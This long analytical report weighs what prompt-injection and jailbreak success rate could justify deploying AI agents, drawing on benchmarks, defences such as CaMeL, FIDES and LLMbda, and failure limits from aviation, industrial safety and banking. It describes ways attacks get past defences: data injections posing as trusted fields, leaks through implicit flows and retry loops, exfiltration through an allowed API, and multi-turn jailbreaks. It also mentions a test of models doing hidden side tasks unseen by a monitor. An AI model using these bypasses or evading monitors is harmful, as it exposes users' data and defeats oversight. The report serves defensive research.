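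The checks seem to add little protection when judged only by attack success rates. Attackers succeeded in five of the 622 completed runs without the checks and in none of the 588 with them. In about two thirds of the pairs of tasks and attacks, the program for the user's task never calls the tool that the attacker needs, so separating the two models is normally enough to stop the attack.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested a different type of attack, which contains no instruction but disguises untrusted text as trusted data. For example, it can make a stranger's comment look like one from a project's maintainer. On a version of AgentDojo, 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 without extra defences, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The table gives the results for some of the defences.

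| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Data injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies rules to tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

With zero successes in 108 attempts, the true attack success rate could still be nearly 3%. CaMeL's design gives a stronger reason to trust its result, because it explains why these attacks fail. However, the design also prevents the agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

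The random tags contain a small security parameter. Each field name gets six unpredictable characters, and the model has instructions to trust only fields with the right ones. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, or 31 bits, and each extra character multiplies that by 36. In a separate test on web pages, attacks with a wrong tag never worked, while those with the right tag worked at least 60% of the time. But in the agent test, attackers could get round the tags by adding a false entry to a list the agent was going to total, such as a bank statement. The model counted the entry despite its missing tag.

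Better design can reduce the loss of usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES hides data from the planning model only when reading it would restrict the agent's later actions. It can also let the planning model see an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injection. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the benchmark, but some attacks succeeded when the checks were turned off.

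Systems from 2026 face the same trade-off. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which uses the programming language Haskell to check an agent's code, resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Enforcing its policies cut the number of completed tasks from 15 to eight out of 21, while CaMeL completed seven. Another system, tacit, uses Scala to stop generated code from sending private data to the wrong place, and resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks.

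### When the code or the policy is wrong

CaMeL's normal mode should have stopped many of the data injections, but 23.1% of them succeeded. The testers traced this to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from a value when the quarantined model extracted it from a tool's output, so the policy allowed it. None succeeded in strict mode, which also tracks what a value reveals indirectly.

Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL. Suppose a public variable starts as "rich", and a program changes it to "not rich" if the user's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a new value, so this one stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter, can also reveal whether the policy blocked an attempt. Each retry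 leaks only one bit, but an attacker who can cause about 20 retries could learn a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL's programs are written in, because features such as error handling make the flow of information hard to analyse. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

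A correct interpreter will still enforce a bad policy. Somebody has to decide which sources to trust and which tools need trusted values, and if the developer labels an email service as trusted by mistake, attackers can get in through it. FIDES treats the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions as trustworthy. An attack in text that the user pastes into the chat, which is the weakness reported in Claude Opus 5.5, would therefore be labeled as trusted.

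### A guarantee that a computer has checked

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out mistakes in tracking labels. Every value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a property called noninterference and had the proof checker Lean verify it. The proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent, including programs the model writes during a run.

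Let $u$ and $u'$ be any two versions of the untrusted data, and $Y$ everything the agent does that requires trust. For a program that always runs to the end, noninterference means that

$$\Pr[Y = y \mid u] = \Pr[Y = y \mid u'] \quad\text{for every } y.$$

This has the same form as the security game for encryption, but the attacker's advantage is exactly zero, and the proof does not assume that any mathematical problem is hard. The attacker may still be able to make the program stop, for example by triggering a policy check, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent finishes its work.

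An agent that followed this rule strictly could never pay an invoice from an email. LLMbda therefore lets a program "endorse" a value, marking it as trusted from then on. The model must write the endorsement into its plan, where a reviewer can see it, before reading any untrusted data. With endorsements allowed, the LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its checks on. The comparison somewhat favors LLMbda because its agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With 16 tasks, both figures are also uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more.

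Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times with the same attack. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Neither run violated the theorem, because the agent's plan had endorsed the file. CaMeL's developers had found the same case in their own evaluation and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

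Without endorsements, LLMbda blocks both the attack and every honest payment that depends on such a file. To make only the honest payments, the agent would have to read the request and judge whether it looked suspicious, and noninterference guarantees nothing about that judgement.

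## How do other fields set a tolerable failure rate?

An operator who lets an agent decide for itself how to act on untrusted text has to accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong. Aircraft designers, plant engineers and banks can't rule out failure either, so they work to published limits on how often it may happen. These limits range from one failure in a billion flight hours to one in ten emergencies, and the strictest cover only accidental failures. The limits for deliberate attacks are much looser and depend on conditions that agents often don't meet.

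### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effect on the people aboard and on the ground. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour for a failure that might injure people, $10^{-7}$ for one that might kill a few, and $10^{-9}$ for a "catastrophic" one, which would cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft.

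British regulators derived the last figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ for all such faults together. Checking the total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

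$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours. Over that time, one kind of failure at the limit would cause 0.09 accidents on average, but 100 kinds would cause nine.

Nobody can show a rate of $10^{-9}$ by testing, so the FAA accepts other evidence. Designers work out which combinations of faults could cause an accident and calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. They can also cite the service record of similar systems. If software is too complex to test exhaustively, they have to show that they developed it by a disciplined process, which must be stricter the more harm a failure would do.

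Besides meeting the number, a design must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. By this rule, a model and a classifier that the same injection might fool would count as one safeguard. If a hidden fault, such as a backup that has failed unnoticed, could combine with one further failure to cause a catastrophe, the FAA requires the designer to assume that the hidden fault is already there and show that the further failure happens no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

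### One failure in ten emergencies

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as a sensor that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The people at risk are usually workers and neighbours. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the instrument maker PR electronics lists the range of failure rates for each. These rates are measured in failures per demand if the system has to act at most once a year, and in dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often.

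| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A failure rate of up to one in ten can be acceptable for a safety system because emergencies are rare. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years and the valve fails to close one time in 200, the plant should expect an accident once in 2,000 years. Similarly, multiplying the number of attacks an agent faces by the attack success rate gives the expected number of successful attacks. But attackers will send more injections to an agent that obeys them, while an unreliable valve doesn't make the pressure rise more often.

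On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. In the earlier example of a fleet, each agent met a hostile page every two days, so the hourly column applies. One failure per 1,000 hostile pages is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ failures per hour, twice the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. If the hourly column didn't apply, the same 0.1% would put the model on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

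Besides calculating failure rates, engineers have to provide a minimum of redundancy and test the equipment regularly in service. If a part breaks unnoticed at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and someone tests it every $T$ hours, the chance that it is broken when needed is about $\lambda T/2$. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, a yearly test gives 0.44%, which is in the SIL 2 range, and a monthly test gives 0.04%, which is in the SIL 3 range. Retesting an agent every month has no such effect, because a model doesn't wear out, and an injection that works today would have worked on the day the model was released.

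Voting on the third edition of the standard closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition mentions artificial intelligence, but according to IEC (2026) the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis.

### A limit on each person's risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges tolerability by an individual's annual risk of death. In 1986 the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applies the guidelines' approach to all workplace hazards. The limit is one in 1,000 a year for almost any group of workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE generally regards a risk below one in a million as insignificant.

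Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The employer has to take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a precaution would prevent £100,000 of harm and cost £110,000, the employer would normally have to pay for it.

In practice this duty matters more than the limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death for construction workers was one in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit. To judge whether an employer has done enough, HSE relies heavily on established good practice, along with the best available science and regular reviews. An agent's operator who took the same approach would keep adding cheap safeguards even after reaching an acceptable attack success rate.

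HSE has a separate limit for disasters. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limits on individual risk would not keep disasters this rare. If 1,000 neighbours each had a one in 10,000 risk of death per year, one would die every ten years on average. If the deaths always came 50 at a time, there would be a disaster every 500 years, ten times as often as HSE allows. Operators of agents have a similar reason to set a separate limit on how many users one injection can harm.

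Experts still disagree about how to apply the framework. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers complain that the nuclear regulator's target for public exposure from a site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1% of the average person's dose from all sources. They promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to have a panel clarify by June what counts as tolerable in the nuclear sector. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

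### Three guesses at a PIN

Login standards have to assume an attacker. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, requires at least 112 bits of security for cryptographic keys. Yet it allows a four-digit PIN to unlock a key stored on a device, because the device must disable itself after at most ten wrong PINs in a row.

Bank cards typically allow three PIN attempts, which gives a thief a 0.03% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN if the bank assigns it at random. Almost all of the protection comes from this limit, since an attacker who could test PINs offline would get through all 10,000 almost instantly.

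At that rate, thieves who steal 100,000 cards a year will guess about 30 PINs correctly. They cannot improve these odds by practising on their own cards, because each card has a different PIN. But the odds can improve if customers choose their own PINs. If 5% of customers used one of three favourite PINs, a thief who tried those three would succeed 5% of the time, more than 160 times as often. NIST therefore recommends blocking common choices.

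For six-digit one-time codes, NIST allows up to 100 consecutive failures, which gives an attacker about a one in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. NIST describes the limit as a balance between the risk of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring locked accounts.

NIST allows fingerprint and face recognition to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. The previous limit was one in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change partly to better technology. The new limit applies to impostors who present their own finger or face. For attackers who use a fake, such as a mask, NIST recommends only that tests show an acceptance rate below 7%, which is up to 700 times the new limit.

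A limit on attempts does little against an attack that works 7% of the time. A system that checks for fakes may allow ten failures before it imposes delays, and an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST therefore allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so the attacker has to steal someone's phone as well as copy their face.

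### Fraud as a business cost

Payment companies can tolerate some fraud because they can put a price on it. EU rules from 2018 state acceptable rates. A payment provider may skip the usual two-factor check on an online card payment that looks low-risk if fraud makes up no more than a set share of the value of its online card payments. The limit is 0.13% for payments of up to €100, 0.06% for payments of up to €250, and 0.01% for payments of up to €500. Larger payments don't qualify. A provider that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption.

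At the highest of these rates, fraud costs 13 cents for every €100 spent. A provider can compare that with the sales it would lose if customers gave up at an extra security check.

The customer usually bears little of the loss. US law, for example, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, and banks and merchants absorb most of the rest. This gives the companies that design the checks a reason to improve them. The bank can also cancel the card and refund the customer, even if nobody recovers the money.

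### Do agents meet the same conditions?

A bank can tolerate a 0.03% chance that a thief guesses a PIN because the thief gets few tries, the bank notices the failures, the loss is limited, and success with one card doesn't help with the next. Agents only partly meet these conditions.

Attackers can be limited to a few tries only if the agent is private, because anyone can practise on their own copy of a public one. Failed attempts are also harder to detect than wrong PINs, because a failed injection may look like any other text on a web page. Operators can count the content that probes flag as suspicious, but the probes miss some attacks.

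The operator has most control over the size of the loss. A €50 daily spending limit on an agent works much like the limit on a bank card, and backups can restore files the agent deletes. But nobody can take back a mailbox full of emails once an agent has sent them to a stranger, and a bank transfer is usually harder to reverse than a card payment. The same model with the same attack success rate could therefore be acceptable with one set of tools and unacceptable with another.

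Agents are least likely to meet the condition that failures be independent. PIN guesses on different cards succeed or fail independently, so a bank that expects 30 guessed PINs a year will rarely see more than 45 and can budget for them. Users of an agent share a model, so an attack that works on one user may work on many others, and years of expected losses can occur in a single day.

### Nature doesn't choose its inputs

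One objection to borrowing accident rates is that, unlike a worn part, an attacker can look for weak points and wait until the backup is off. The standards reflect this difference. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that designers must consider, and IEC says that its series sets no requirements for malicious acts beyond the analysis of hazards and risks. Both refer to separate standards for security. Anyone who proposed $10^{-9}$ as a target for resisting prompt injection would be using a number that aviation does not apply to attackers.

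The objection concerns how engineers predict a failure rate, so it doesn't prevent anyone from deciding how much harm is acceptable. HSE's limits apply to a person's yearly risk of death, whatever the hazard, and the EU's fraud limits apply to losses to criminals who constantly change their methods. An operator could likewise set a limit on outcomes, such as the number of mailboxes leaked per year, without predicting the attackers' methods.

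The operator would still need evidence that the agent will stay within the limit. Payment providers get this evidence from experience, because fraud is common and each loss is small. A provider that handles ten million payments a quarter, one in 1,000 of them fraudulent, sees 10,000 frauds and will quickly notice if the number doubles. A company whose agent can read its trade secrets might see no incidents for years, and the first one could do irreparable damage. That company cannot learn of the danger in time by counting incidents, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on past attacks, such as a design that denies the agent access to the secrets.

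## What attack success rate could justify deploying an agent?

An operator can find an acceptable attack success rate by starting from the harm they are willing to accept and working backwards. If they will tolerate $H$ successful attacks a year and expect $E$ hostile exposures, the failure threshold is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{H}{E}.$$

The acceptable attack success rate depends much more on what a successful attack can do and how much hostile text the agent reads than on which model the operator picks.

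### One leaked mailbox a year

Take the fleet from before, with 10,000 agents that each read 500 pages a day and one page in 1,000 hostile. Over a year they meet about 1.8 million hostile pages. Each agent can read its user's mail and write to anyone, so one successful injection may leak a whole mailbox. If the company will tolerate one such leak a year, the threshold is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}825{,}000} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

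or about five in ten million. To support that figure by testing, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 5.5 million independent attacks without a single success.

Claude Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark is about 1,800 times too high. At that rate, the company would reach its limit with five or six agents.

The safeguards would also have to run almost continuously. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time when the safeguards are off and never when they are on. Five hours without them would then use up the year's tolerance. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real gap that lasted eleven months, until April 2026.

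If attackers plant ten times as many injections, the threshold falls to a tenth, even if the agent and the company stay the same. An operator should therefore start with a high estimate of the hostile share and recalculate when flagged content on incoming pages increases.

### Taking permissions away

Now suppose the same agents cannot send data out. An injection can still make an agent delete files or write a false summary, which an employee has to notice and correct. If the company accepts one such incident per agent every five years, or 2,000 a year across the fleet, the threshold rises to 0.11%. Fable 5.1's benchmark rate would just meet it.

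If an agent can pay suppliers, the company can set its tolerance in money. If it budgets $B$ dollars a year for losses and loses an average of $L$ dollars per successful attack, it can tolerate $H = B/L$ successful attacks a year. The table uses a budget of $100,000 and assumes that every successful attack takes the maximum payment.

| What the agents can do | Tolerated successes a year | Threshold | Failed attacks needed to support it |
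|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and write to anyone | 1 | 0.000055% | 5.5 million |
| Pay up to $5,000 per incident | 20 | 0.0011% | 270,000 |
| Pay up to $50 per incident | 2,000 | 0.11% | 2,700 |
| Read mail, but send nothing out | 2,000 | 0.11% | 2,700 |

The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 2,000, although every row assumes the same model and attackers. Changing the model usually makes less difference. The single-attempt rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by a factor of four on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the best and worst models in PromptArmor's office tasks differed by a factor of about 38. The tolerances are invented, and another company would choose different ones.

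Restricting an agent's surroundings can also lower the attack success rate. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. A single attempt against the same model on a graphical desktop with extended thinking succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The looser threshold applies only if the agent truly lacks the permission. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that restricted where it could send data but allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor hid an injection in a document and got Cowork to send a user's confidential files out through that API. An operator who had classified this agent as unable to send data would have used a threshold 2,000 times too high.

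A cap on each payment doesn't limit every kind of financial harm either. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested agents that trade shares based on news. In a simulation on past market data, one false item caused about $16,000 of trades per agent. That figure is the value of the shares traded, not the loss. The attacker would earn an estimated $10 or so per agent by trading ahead of it. The false item costs less than a cent to produce and reaches every agent that reads the same feed. If the effect scales proportionally, 10,000 agents would make $160 million of trades and earn the attacker $100,000. An operator of that many agents needs a limit on their combined trades per hour, whatever the average attack success rate.

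### Which measured rate belongs in the comparison?

The measured rate must use the same unit as $E$. The operator needs an attempt-level rate if $E$ is the number of hostile pages, but if $E$ is the number of attackers who can each try repeatedly, the operator needs the scenario-level rate for the number of attempts each attacker can make. The two rates can differ greatly. VentureBeat cites a test by the security company Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation over several turns.

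Judges' mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. According to Nguyen and colleagues, if a judge wrongly reports success in a share $f$ of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false report in $K$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$. With $f = 1\%$ and 90 attempts, a tester would record about 60% of scenarios as broken even if no attack had worked.

An operator should then use the highest attack success rate consistent with the test results. Auto mode stopped all 720 attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.42% on the most generous reading and 4.1% on the cautious one. Both exceed the 0.11% limit for the deployment in which agents can't send anything out, so the test does not support even that deployment.

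The rate should also come from attackers who have practised on the defended agent. In Anthropic's September coding test, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against the Opus 5 set-up from 2.68% to 90.93%. For the fleet of 10,000, that would raise the number of successful attacks a year from about 49,000 to about 1.7 million.

An average over scenarios is also too favourable, because an attacker can aim at the weakest one. In the September browsing test, attackers broke Opus 5 in only seven of 110 scenarios, but about a third of their attempts in those seven worked. Most injections on the web are not so well aimed, so applying that rate to all 1.8 million hostile pages would be far too pessimistic. The operator can instead consider practised attackers separately from everyone else. If practised attackers make only 100 attacks a year and a third of those attacks work, the company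 has 33 leaked mailboxes from this group alone. To stay within one leak a year, it needs a success rate below 1% for its most skilled attackers and a far lower one for everyone else.

Nobody has published evidence on this scale. The largest competition described earlier had a twentieth of the attempts that the first row of the table requires, and thousands of the competition's attempts succeeded.

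### Does the attack pay?

An operator might ask instead whether attacking the agent is worth anyone's while. If an attempt costs $c$ and a success brings in $b$, an attacker with success rate $p$ makes $pb - c$ on average and loses money when

$$p < \frac{c}{b}.$$

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives this condition for a population of attackers and defenders who copy whatever strategy pays. If an attempt costs a dollar and a stolen mailbox sells for $100, attackers give up once the success rate falls below 1%. But an email costs almost nothing to send. At a hundredth of a cent each, the rate has to fall below one in a million, close to the threshold for one leak a year. The false news item costs a cent and could bring in $100,000, so an even chance of reaching all the agents is worth $50,000.

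Developing an attack can take much more effort than sending it. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) divide the attacker's average effort per target by the attack success rate to get the average effort per success, including failed attempts. They compare this with the expected number of guesses a password withstands. Their defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages cut the average success rate on a small Llama model from 74.9% to 14.5%. If attackers spent the same effort on each request, each success would take 5.2 times as much effort, a gain of 2.4 bits in cryptographic terms.

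Leaving failed attacks out of the average cost can make a defence look much weaker than it is. *SecPO* gives dollar costs for an automated attack that generated new injections from earlier ones, with up to 800 attempts on each of 80 examples. The published averages cover only the attacks that worked. The last column is an estimate of the full cost per success, assuming each failed attack used all 800 attempts at the same price per attempt.

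| Target | Attack success rate | Average cost of attacks that worked | Estimated cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 81.3% | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | $2.68 | $6 |

An attacker spends about six times as much against SecPO as against Meta-SecAlign when only successful attacks are counted, and about 75 times as much when failed attacks are included.

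A sensible attacker would pay less than the amounts in the last column. Half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.5 took 29 attempts or fewer. An attacker who gave up on each target after 29 attempts would have had about five successes for roughly $120, or $25 each instead of $340. An attacker can also reuse an injection that works, so even one that cost $1,300 to find would cost $1.30 per inbox across a thousand inboxes.

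*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines effort and success in one number by giving a jailbreak a lower score the more steps it took. In the paper's experiments, however, a successful attack that needs every permitted step still scores at least 0.8, compared with 1 for an immediate success. A defence that made every successful attack use all the permitted steps, but blocked none, could therefore lower the rate only from 100% to 80%.

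The cost criterion suits criminals who want money, but it is of little use against a spy agency or a vandal, who may accept a loss. It also leaves out the victim's loss, which can be much larger than the attacker's gain. A company's leaked mailbox may be worth $100 to a thief and cost the company millions.

### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one jailbreak that works, so the share that fail hardly matters. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers for such requests cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But it was particularly interested in whether they could stop universal jailbreaks, which it considers the greatest risk of real harm.

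Testers can measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new technique. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

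A fortyfold increase in effort is progress, but it adds just over five bits of security. At $200 an hour for an expert, the price of a break rose from about $33 to $1,400. The increase also applied to only one kind of misuse. Xander Davies of the institute noted in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers needed five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

Expert hours are easier to understand than a success rate, and they reflect an attacker who adapts. But the figure depends on which experts did the work and what they already knew, and it can drop suddenly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so seven hours of a person's time is no longer a safe estimate of the effort an attack requires.

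*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of jailbreaks in dollars. The researchers randomly combined 67 known techniques, such as role-play, false authority and text encodings, and tried 1,000 combinations on each of four models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which included chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

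When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% at random. The experts also found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a good result for those two models, but it doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. If the random sample was representative, up to 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could be universal, which would be about 300,000 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, and they present the dollar figure for an unbroken model only as a lower bound.

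### Doing better than people

Anthropic used a different criterion when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user who approves commands by hand.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Auto mode would have blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

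People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

Adding a human reviewer to the auto mode classifier would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. In the published figures, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have reduced the misses to 110. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of the ones that auto mode missed.

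The study probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because the testers worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own files at risk. But ordinary users don't seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may use the two modes for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

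Auto mode does better than a reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands, but that does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It cut the share of missed commands by a factor of about eight. That benefit disappears if users respond by letting their agents run longer on riskier tasks, until there are about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic advertises longer unattended runs as a reason to use auto mode.

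Different people also make different mistakes, while all users share one classifier. The vendor planted the commands used in the experiment, so the results don't measure how often an attacker who has practised against auto mode would succeed.

### What developers and regulators use now

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, published under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives its conclusions in words. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four threat models became more severe, but neither went above "low". Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that these words have no strict definition, and would lean towards "medium". The threat models cover misaligned AI, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not a customer's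 agent that obeys a hidden instruction.

Developers can attach numbers to such conclusions. According to VentureBeat, an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 lists conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. One is a model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 scored 18%.

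For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The success rate is not one of the four. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale is for deciding how urgently to respond to a known jailbreak, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether an agent is ready to deploy.

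OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm, and leaves the company to judge what is sufficient. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define measurable levels of risk and say which they accept, but it does not set the levels.

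In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. It advised them to limit the damage an attack can do and, where the remaining risk is too high, to consider whether a language model is the right tool.

None of these documents sets a maximum acceptable attack success rate for an agent. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues define alongside their tests, comes closest. Under it, developers should deploy safeguards good enough that no known or easily discovered combination of common techniques works reliably for weapons or cyberattacks. The 75% figure in their tests is the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, so one that works on 70% of requests in an area would not count. Timm and colleagues state that a model that meets the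 standard may still be insecure.

In practice, the buyer often decides whether an agent's attack success rate is acceptable. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for attack success rates by type of task and number of attempts, and to treat a missing answer as a risk. In February 2026, it found that Anthropic published such figures for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 and Google reported only improvements over its earlier models.

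### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison has argued for years that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for and use the remaining 1%. When Anthropic published its study of human reviewers, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about injections than accidents, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

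Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous arrangement, an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. He was referring to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 to a known fault that earlier flights had survived. On that view, a long run without incidents can make people more careless without making the agent any safer.

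Defenders of managed risk reply that the alternative is rarely perfect security. Anthropic accepts that auto mode leaves some risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute argues that imperfect safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models become as capable.

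For the fleet of 10,000 agents, the arithmetic supports Willison. A defence that stops 99% of attacks lets through about 18,000 a year, which exceeds every limit in the table of permissions. One person with one agent would meet about 180 hostile pages a year, and about two attacks would succeed. That risk could be tolerable if the agent works in a sandbox on backed-up files, but accepting it would be reckless if the agent held the only copy of something important or the password to a bank account.

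The two sides disagree most about whether attackers can find the remaining 1% at will. The results of adaptive attacks suggest that they often can, at least against products that anyone can practise on. Willison is therefore right about agents with all three parts of the trifecta. Anthropic is also right that auto mode is better than asking people to click "approve" a hundred times a day.

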